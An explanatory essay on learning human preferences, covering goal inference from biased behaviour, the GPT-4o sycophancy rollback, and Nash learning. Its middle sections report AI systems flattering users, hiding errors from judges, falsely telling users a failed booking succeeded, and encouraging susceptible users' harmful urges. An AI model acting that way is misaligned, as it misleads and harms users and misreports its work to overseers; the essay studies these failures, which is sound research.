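| Reading | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for following the routine, 0 for departing from it | Picks the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for following the routine, 0 for departing from it | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the routine |

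All three readings predict every cup correctly, but they have very different implications for a system that is supposed to help. The system should put the kettle on in the morning if the first is right and hide the tea if the second is right, while the third gives it no goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with science, where choosing between two theories that always make the same predictions makes no practical difference. Preferences are different because a system acts on the reward as well as the prediction.

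For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. They also borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the system adopts, under some reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

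The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, in four steps.

1. Measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
2. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
3. Each pair in the table consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code, so all three are close to the minimum.
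4. The intended pair, with the person's real values and real biases, has an opposite. Flip the sign of the reward and make the planner flip it back. This takes a few extra characters, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact negation.

They also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A faithful planner has to specify the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the intended pair is a single character. But even if the conjecture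 is false, the fourth step is enough to rule out simplicity as a way of recovering goals.

### Assumptions that settle the question

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

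In one example from the literature, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. We could tell them apart by looking at how she decides, but only if we knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob. We could also watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but we would still have to assume that she generally tries to get what she wants.

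In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also acted partly at random. The team trained a neural network to infer both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. They then had a perfect planner act on each inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

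| What the method assumes | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about rationality; planner and rewards learned together | 2.6% |
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to rational; planner starts there, then adapts | 86.4% |
| The rewards are already known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 89.5% |

The method with no assumption about rationality was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfectly rational person's moves, against 63.6 per cent for the version that started from near-rationality. It also earned the same 2.6 per cent for all 12 kinds of people, as we would expect if the learned planner did not use the reward, which would be the "no goal" reading from the tea example. A designer who checked only the predictions would have chosen this method,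 even though it was the only one that learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

The results for the other methods are less encouraging than they look. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. They also assumed that a person has the same biases in every task, which they admit is a strong assumption.

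Designers who use the Bradley–Terry model also make the normative assumption that people usually choose the response they value more. The comparisons can't confirm this, because people with the opposite values who usually chose the response they valued less would produce the same data.

### A short-sighted person

Such an assumption can make a person's goals identifiable and still be false. Suppose a person can walk to a nearby prize worth 2 to them or a distant prize worth 5, and walking doesn't reduce the value of either. They only look four steps ahead, and the distant prize is further away than that, so they treat it as worth 0 when they decide. With β = 1, they choose the nearby prize with probability σ(2 − 0) ≈ 0.88.

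An observer who assumes the person has foresight looks for two values that explain this split, and concludes that the nearby prize is worth 2 more than the distant one, when it is actually worth 3 less. A system acting on this conclusion would take the person to the wrong prize every time, and more observations from the same spot would make the observer more confident in the mistake.

An observer who knows about the four-step limit concludes instead that the nearby prize is worth 2 and that these choices give no information about the distant one. To learn its value, the observer needs to watch the person choose from a starting point within four steps of both prizes. From there, the person goes for the bigger prize σ(5 − 2) = 95 per cent of the time. The first observer can also tell from this reversal that something is wrong, because no single pair of values explains both sets of choices under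 the assumption of foresight.

The example simplifies a grid from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). They simulated people with several biases in small random environments and tried to infer which of 64 possible rewards each person had. Treating biased people as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias often gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also gave better results than assuming there was none.

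The team used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's true reward. Experimenters could ask people about their reward, but interpreting the answers would also require a model of how what people say relates to what they want.

### Which errors a human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in a designer's model of human behavior are harmless. They assume the designer has unlimited data about a person's behavior but interprets it with the wrong model. An error is harmless if the learned reward is still guaranteed to meet one of two standards. The stricter standard requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, and the looser one only requires it to have the right optimal policies.

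| Assumed human model | Errors tolerated if the full ranking must be right | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | A wrong choice sharpness, and nothing else | Any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Perfect optimality | None; it can't recover the ranking even when it is true | None |

A wrong estimate of choice sharpness, which is how consistently a person picks the better option, is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. If A is worth 1 more than B and the person's sharpness is 2, they choose A 88 per cent of the time. A designer who assumes a sharpness of 1 infers a gap of 2. The same error doubles every other gap, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

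This tolerance has two limits. First, one value of β must apply everywhere. If annotators' β is three times as high on factual questions as on essays, the fitted gaps on factual questions will be three times too large relative to those on essays. A policy that must trade one off against the other will then favour factual questions too much. Second, RLHF weighs the reward against a KL penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, τ.

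The short-sighted person fails even the looser standard, because their most frequent action is not the best one. If the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are wrong, none of the standard human models can guarantee the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate call the result for the discount factor quite surprising, since researchers usually choose its value somewhat arbitrarily.

These theorems are about when an exact match is guaranteed. They don't show that using a discount of 0.98 in place of 0.99 would lead to disaster, and Skalse and Abate expect a small error to give similar policies. Designers need to know how quickly the policies get worse as the error grows.

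### How much damage a small error does

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer and an encouraging one. The discouraging answer is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal, a small error in the assumed human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The paper proves that for any dataset, any assumed model and any small margin, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model, measured by KL divergence, in every state and for every reward. The dataset consists of this person's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

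In their example, a person whose goal is a hidden value θ chooses a number between 0 and 1. They tend to choose high numbers if θ is high and low numbers if it is low, with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, they become a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval can be so narrow that this exception hardly changes their overall behaviour. Even so, it makes a choice of 0.9 overwhelming evidence that θ is almost zero, when we would otherwise infer that θ is high.

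The encouraging answer excludes people like this. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters. In plain terms, if we plot that logarithm against θ, the curve has a single hump and bends by at least some amount c everywhere. The quirk breaks this rule by adding a second spike far from the first. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

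expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

With a divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.02 when c = 1, but the limit rises to 2 when c = 0.01, which may make it useless. Hong and colleagues use a simple navigation problem to show that the assumption can also fail without a contrived quirk.

The likelihood function for the reward gap between two responses has a single peak, but the peak is flatter when people nearly all agree, so a small error in the human model shifts the estimate much more. Suppose annotators click at random 1 per cent of the time and the designer's model leaves this out. If the true gap is 1, the fitted gap is 0.99. If the true gap is 6.9, people should prefer the better response 99.9 per cent of the time, but the random clicks lower this to 99.4 per cent and the fitted gap to 5.1. Christiano and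 colleagues' model guards against this by including a 10 per cent chance of a random answer.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the inferred rewards steadily became more accurate as the human models did. The team first simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning the task. They then asked 10 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward kept falling as the team shifted the assumed human model from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy.

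This is good evidence that the worst case is rare in tasks of this kind, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the assumed human model moved directly towards the right answer, which may not happen when a designer improves a model by guesswork.

### When biases help

A person's choices can be more informative when they are biased in a known way. Error-free choices show only the order of a person's preferences, but mistakes also show how strong those preferences are, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy choices identify it completely.

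Short-sightedness can also make a person's goal easier to infer. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. An observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer the goal. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way whatever the goal. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. Watching the first driver removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about the goal, while watching the second removed half of it.

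In the small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested improved the inference at some strength, except a distorted sense of gains and losses. These improvements require an accurate model of the bias, and the people were again simulated. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

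## When what people approve of is not what benefits them

When designers train a system on people's approval, they reward it for winning approval by any means. If people approve of something that harms them, such as flattery or a well-hidden mistake, training makes it more common. This can happen even when the learned score matches people's judgements perfectly, because the judgements themselves are mistaken. In over-optimisation, by contrast, the score departs from the judgements people would give.

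The best-known example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their actions more than the facts justify.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

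The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's account does not report any test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

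OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

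The A/B test failed as an independent check, even though it used real people, because it measured their approval, which the update also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would pass such a test more easily. The experts instead compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

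In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How people respond to agreement

Sycophancy was not confined to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human replies came from Reddit users and professional columnists. A language model marked whether each reply explicitly endorsed or rejected what the person asking had done or planned to do. The study's version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update.

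The *Science* paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This must mean percentage points. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model. Among replies that took a side, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time, with an average of 87%. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models' rate is 2.2 times the human rate. A 49% increase on the human rate would give only 58%, which is lower than any model's rate.

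The figure of 49 seems to be an average over three datasets, combining the 48-point gap with rates of 51 per cent on Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster and 47 per cent on statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The statements have no human baseline, so the 48-point gap is the better figure to quote. However, that gap leaves out replies that took no explicit side, which were more than half of each model's replies and two-thirds of the human ones. If we count those replies as non-endorsements, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than humans did.

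Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one side or the other. The table shows how far the supportive replies moved people's answers on a seven-point scale, relative to the critical ones.

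| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the source more and said they were more likely to return to it. A warmer or colder tone did not significantly change the replies' effect on their judgement. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

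The experiments had no neutral condition; the team had found that people often read neutral replies as support. The critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from the criticism and not from the flattery. The results also concern what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

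The ratings are the worrying result for preference learning, because training on ratings like these would favour the supportive replies. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. If people choose the supportive reply 60 per cent of the time and the reference policy gives both replies equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of weight τ = 0.1 gives the supportive reply 98 per cent of the time.

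### Judges who see only part of the work

People can also approve of a bad result because they don't know about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses judges who see only part of what a system did, such as a log of its work. Such a judge forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the log with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this preference as a judgement of what really happened, so it trains the system to do work that looks good to the judge.

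Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A variant shows how hiding an error can earn more approval than fixing it. Suppose an assistant is cleaning a company's sales data when a bug deletes some rows. A flawless run is worth 10 to the user. Fixing the bug takes time and leaves an error message in the log, which reduces the value to 8. If the assistant hides the error, the log looks clean, but the faulty data leaves the user 5 worse off.

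The judge can see the log but not the data. When the log is clean, the judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a flawless run and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden error. The judge therefore values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

| What the assistant does | What the judge sees | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the error | An error message, then a repair | 8 | 8 |
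| Hides the error | A clean log | −5 | 8.5 |
| Reports the error and stops | An error message | 0 | 0 |

With a choice sharpness of 1, the judge prefers the hidden error to the repair 62 per cent of the time, since σ(8.5 − 8) ≈ 0.62. More comparisons would only make the estimate of that 62 per cent more precise. Hiding the error scores higher than repairing it as long as the judge suspects fewer than 2 in 15 clean logs, or about 13 per cent.

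A judge who knew how often the assistant hid errors would not make this mistake. If half of all clean logs concealed an error, the judge would value a clean log at 2.5 and clearly prefer the repair. Lang and colleagues point out that the problem disappears for a perfect reasoner who knows the policy exactly. But real judges don't know the policy, and it keeps changing during training.

They call this failure deceptive inflation. The system gains approval by making judges overestimate its work more than the best policy would. Too much suspicion causes the opposite failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop judges underestimating its work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They also prove a result for cases where what the judge sees depends only on what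 happened, with no randomness. If RLHF rejects a truly optimal policy in favour of a worse one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The same argument applies to DPO, since it learns from the same comparisons.

### Experiments on misleading judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce this kind of behaviour in language models. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the judges saw only part of the work in the time allowed.

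For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on users' votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
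|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that judges were likely to try. Judges still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become lazier.

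A comparison run supports the view that the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models were small and the judges were rushed, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied ratings from users instead of paid annotators. They trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings if they believed the booking had succeeded.

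In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urges. The model learned to identify this minority from their background descriptions. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, it encouraged them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

The closed-form solution for RLHF suggests why such a small minority is enough. It sets the probabilities of responses separately for each prompt, so most users' high ratings for sound advice don't lower the probability of harmful encouragement for someone whose messages show that they would welcome it. The experiment made susceptible users easy to identify, because the team had asked a language model to write signs of gullibility or dependence into their descriptions. It shows that a model can learn to identify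 such users in training, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice or how clearly their messages would reveal this.

Both experiments are now two years old and used models that were small even then. Cheng and colleagues later found that real people, whom the simulation lacked, preferred the supportive replies. But the study did not train a model on their ratings, so it tests the incentive and not the result of training.

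### Preferences that the system can change

In the cases so far, a person with settled interests approves of something that doesn't serve those interests. A system can also change what a person wants, and the person may then disagree with their earlier self about whether the system helped.

Suppose a system can recommend either piano practice or short videos to a person each evening. The person values practice at 5 and videos at 1. After 30 evenings of videos, they value videos at 8 and practice at 2. If they practise instead, their tastes stay the same. What the system should recommend depends on whether it should go by the person's tastes before or after the videos changed them.

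| Whose judgement counts | What the system recommends | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the time of each evening | Videos, if it plans more than 70 evenings ahead | The system gains by changing the person's tastes |
| The person's at the start | Practice, permanently | The system also ignores changes that the person would welcome, such as a new interest |
| Both, so the system acts only if they agree | Neither | The system is no help whenever tastes could change |

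The figure of 70 comes from adding up the values. Over 70 evenings, practice totals 70 × 5 = 350. Videos total 30 × 1 + 40 × 8 = 350, and after that their total is higher.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, but this model uses a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences and the system's actions can change θ. The same outcome can then have different rewards depending on which θ we use to evaluate it. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

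The piano example also shows a risk in OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A system that plans only for the next week recommends practice, because the benefit of changing the person's tastes would come later, while a system that plans for the next year recommends videos. Longer-term measures can correct for flattery that people come to regret, but they also give the system a stronger incentive to change people so that they don't regret it. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings after the conversation, when the supportive model had already made them more certain that they were right.

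### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Advocates of assistance games claim they remove the AI's incentive to deceive. Developers who keep using RLHF have to either improve the human judgements it trains on or detect the damage afterwards.

One way to improve people's feedback is to ask for it later, when they know how things turned out. Waiting is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) shows judges a simulation of what would happen next before asking for their verdict. In three tasks where an AI gave advice, and in experiments with people, this left users better off than immediate feedback did, while their satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on the simulation revealing the harm. According to the paper, a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

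In the sales data example, a simulation must expose about one hidden error in five before the repair wins most comparisons. This assumes that judges always prefer the repair when the error is exposed, and still prefer the clean log 62 per cent of the time when the error stays hidden. An exposed error counts as one lost comparison however much damage it did, so rare disasters have little effect on the fitted reward.

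Better-informed judges would remove the cause of the problem. Wen and colleagues found evidence for this when they used true correctness as the reward, but that required tasks with known answers. Giving judges more time is not always enough. For arguments, Wen and colleagues used judgements from people with no time limit, and the resulting model still misled the rushed judges. Researchers have also proposed using AI to help judges, for instance by writing critiques or tests. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

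If judges can't see everything, the designer can try to model what they believe. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had learned the wrong policy. Modeling the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the system kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not it had used a trick for suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal which the judge would prefer. The method also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, which were given in the simulations but would be hard to measure in real people.

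Dedicated tests are the easiest remedy. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Cheng and colleagues, whose datasets could serve as such a test, call for regulators to require audits before release. Such a test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, since that model flattered users in general.

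Harmful behaviour is harder to catch when a model targets only susceptible users. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a test with 100 randomly chosen user profiles has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Even with thousands of profiles, a model that harmed every susceptible user would have an average failure rate of only 2 per cent. Testers need to include susceptible users deliberately and report their results separately, which requires knowing in advance what makes a user susceptible.

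Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour during training. Adding safety data reduced it only a little but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in some settings the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

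## Replacing the reward with a game between policies

A single score may fail to represent even honest, well-informed judgements, because a group can have circular preferences when none of its members do. Suppose 100 people rank three responses to the same prompt.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

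Sixty people prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. To match them, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible when each option gets a single number.

Nash learning, a method from Munos and colleagues, instead aims for a policy whose responses people prefer at least as often as those of any other policy.

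### When a score is enough

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle to a score that agrees with every majority. If there are no ties and no cycles, one response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start from any response, move to one that beats it, and carry on until we returned to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

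Such a score only has to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. The Bradley–Terry model also has to fit the percentage who prefer each response, so it can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and three others rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the other responses by three votes to two. But X wins seven of its ten comparisons and Z only six, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts X first. X may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

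Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, they use a random-ranking model in which each response has a weight. Each annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits and there are at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows, and Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF can't fully represent human preferences.

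That conclusion depends heavily on the panel of annotators having a fixed size. Under the same random-ranking model, someone drawn from the wider population prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so the population has no cycles. The panel's cycles arise by chance, because with three annotators and thousands of responses of similar quality, some set of three responses will form a cycle. If the panel is only a sample of the people the system will serve, these cycles are noise, and asking more people about the same responses would remove them. The cycle among the 100 people above, by contrast, would persist in a larger population with the same mix of rankings.

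There is little evidence that real preferences over language-model responses contain such cycles. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study of voters by Kurrild-Klitgaard. Most preference data can't show whether cycles exist, because a dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can't contain a cycle, and neither can one annotator's ranking of four responses. To find out, researchers would need many people to compare every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt.

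Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, deliberately built cycles into a dataset called CyclicPreference to test their own preference model. Their model predicted the cyclic choices almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that their model can learn a cycle. Because the cycles were put there on purpose, the dataset doesn't show how often people's preferences form one.

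It is more useful to ask how much of people's preferences no score can explain. In the example, A's win rate against B is 10 points above an even split, B's against C is 20 points above, and C's against A is 15 points above. Differences between scores must add up to zero around the loop, but these margins add up to 45 points, so any set of scores is wrong by at least 15 points on some pair. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that as this unexplained part shrinks, Nash learning and RLHF approach the same policy. A developer who finds that the unexplained part is small therefore has little reason to switch from RLHF to Nash learning.

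### The preference game

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. The preference model is usually a language model that processes both responses together. It must run 4,950 times to compare every pair among 100 responses, whereas a reward model runs 100 times to score them all. Its estimate for a given pair can also depend on which response comes first.

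Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by turning each response into a vector. In two dimensions, if response i has the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping the two responses flips the sign. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same margin. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

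Two policies, π and π′, then answer the same prompts. The payoff to π is

P(π preferred to π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where P(π preferred to π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. Each policy loses payoff for moving away from the reference policy. One player chooses π to raise this number and the other chooses π′ to lower it. With a positive penalty, and policies limited to responses that the reference policy can give, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy π* in it.

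The main guarantee follows in three steps when τ = 0.

1. Against a copy of itself, π* wins exactly half the time, because the two are interchangeable.
2. In equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by switching from π* to any other policy.
3. The opponent's gain would be π*'s loss, so π* wins at least half the time against every policy.

With the penalty, a rival policy π′ can beat π* more than half the time, but only if it is further from the reference policy than π* is. Its win rate can exceed one half by at most τ times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from the reference.

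Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that this changes the definition of an aligned policy. It now only has to be a policy that no rival can systematically beat, rather than one that maximises some hidden utility.

### The equilibrium of the example

Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 20 parts because B beats C by 20 points, while B gets 15 parts and C gets 10. We can check this by calculating how often the mixture wins against each response.

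- Against A: (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.65)/9 = 0.5
- Against B: (4 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.30)/9 = 0.5
- Against C: (4 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.50)/9 = 0.5

No single response beats the mixture, so no combination of them can either.

Ranking the responses by average success gives a different answer. Against an opponent that gives A, B and C equally often, A wins 48.3 per cent of the time, B 53.3 per cent and C 48.3 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair also puts B first. It gives A and C the same score and B a score 0.20 higher, which predicts that B beats A 55 per cent of the time, but B actually beats A only 40 per cent of the time.

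The fit also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. If the developer compares A with B three times as often as the other pairs, and the percentages stay the same, the fit puts A first. The equilibrium depends only on the percentages, provided the preference model has learned them accurately.

With a penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(P(y preferred to π*)/τ).

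This is the IPO solution, except that the opposing responses come from π* itself instead of a fixed policy. The next table shows the shares of A, B and C when the reference policy produces all three equally often.

| τ | RLHF on the Bradley–Terry scores | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11%, 79%, 11% | 34%, 40%, 26% |
| 0.02 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 42%, 36%, 22% |
| Close to 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 44%, 33%, 22% |

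Scores and win rates are on different scales, so the same τ doesn't mean the same strength of penalty in both columns. But as the penalty weakens, RLHF approaches a policy that always gives B, and a policy that always gives A beats it 60 per cent of the time.

### One algorithm, step by step

A policy can learn the equilibrium by playing against itself. The method below uses mirror descent, a standard technique in which each update improves the policy a little while keeping it close to the previous version. If π_t is the policy in round t and η is the step size, the update is

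π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y preferred to π_t)).

The first two factors blend the current policy with the reference, and the third gives more weight to responses that beat the current policy. For a language model, each round goes as follows.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Estimate how often each response beats the current policy, by comparing it with other samples.
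3. Take two responses to the same prompt and calculate from the update what the logarithm of their probability ratio should be. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, as in DPO.
4. Train the policy to minimise the squared difference between its actual log-ratio and that target.
5. Make the new policy the opponent and repeat.

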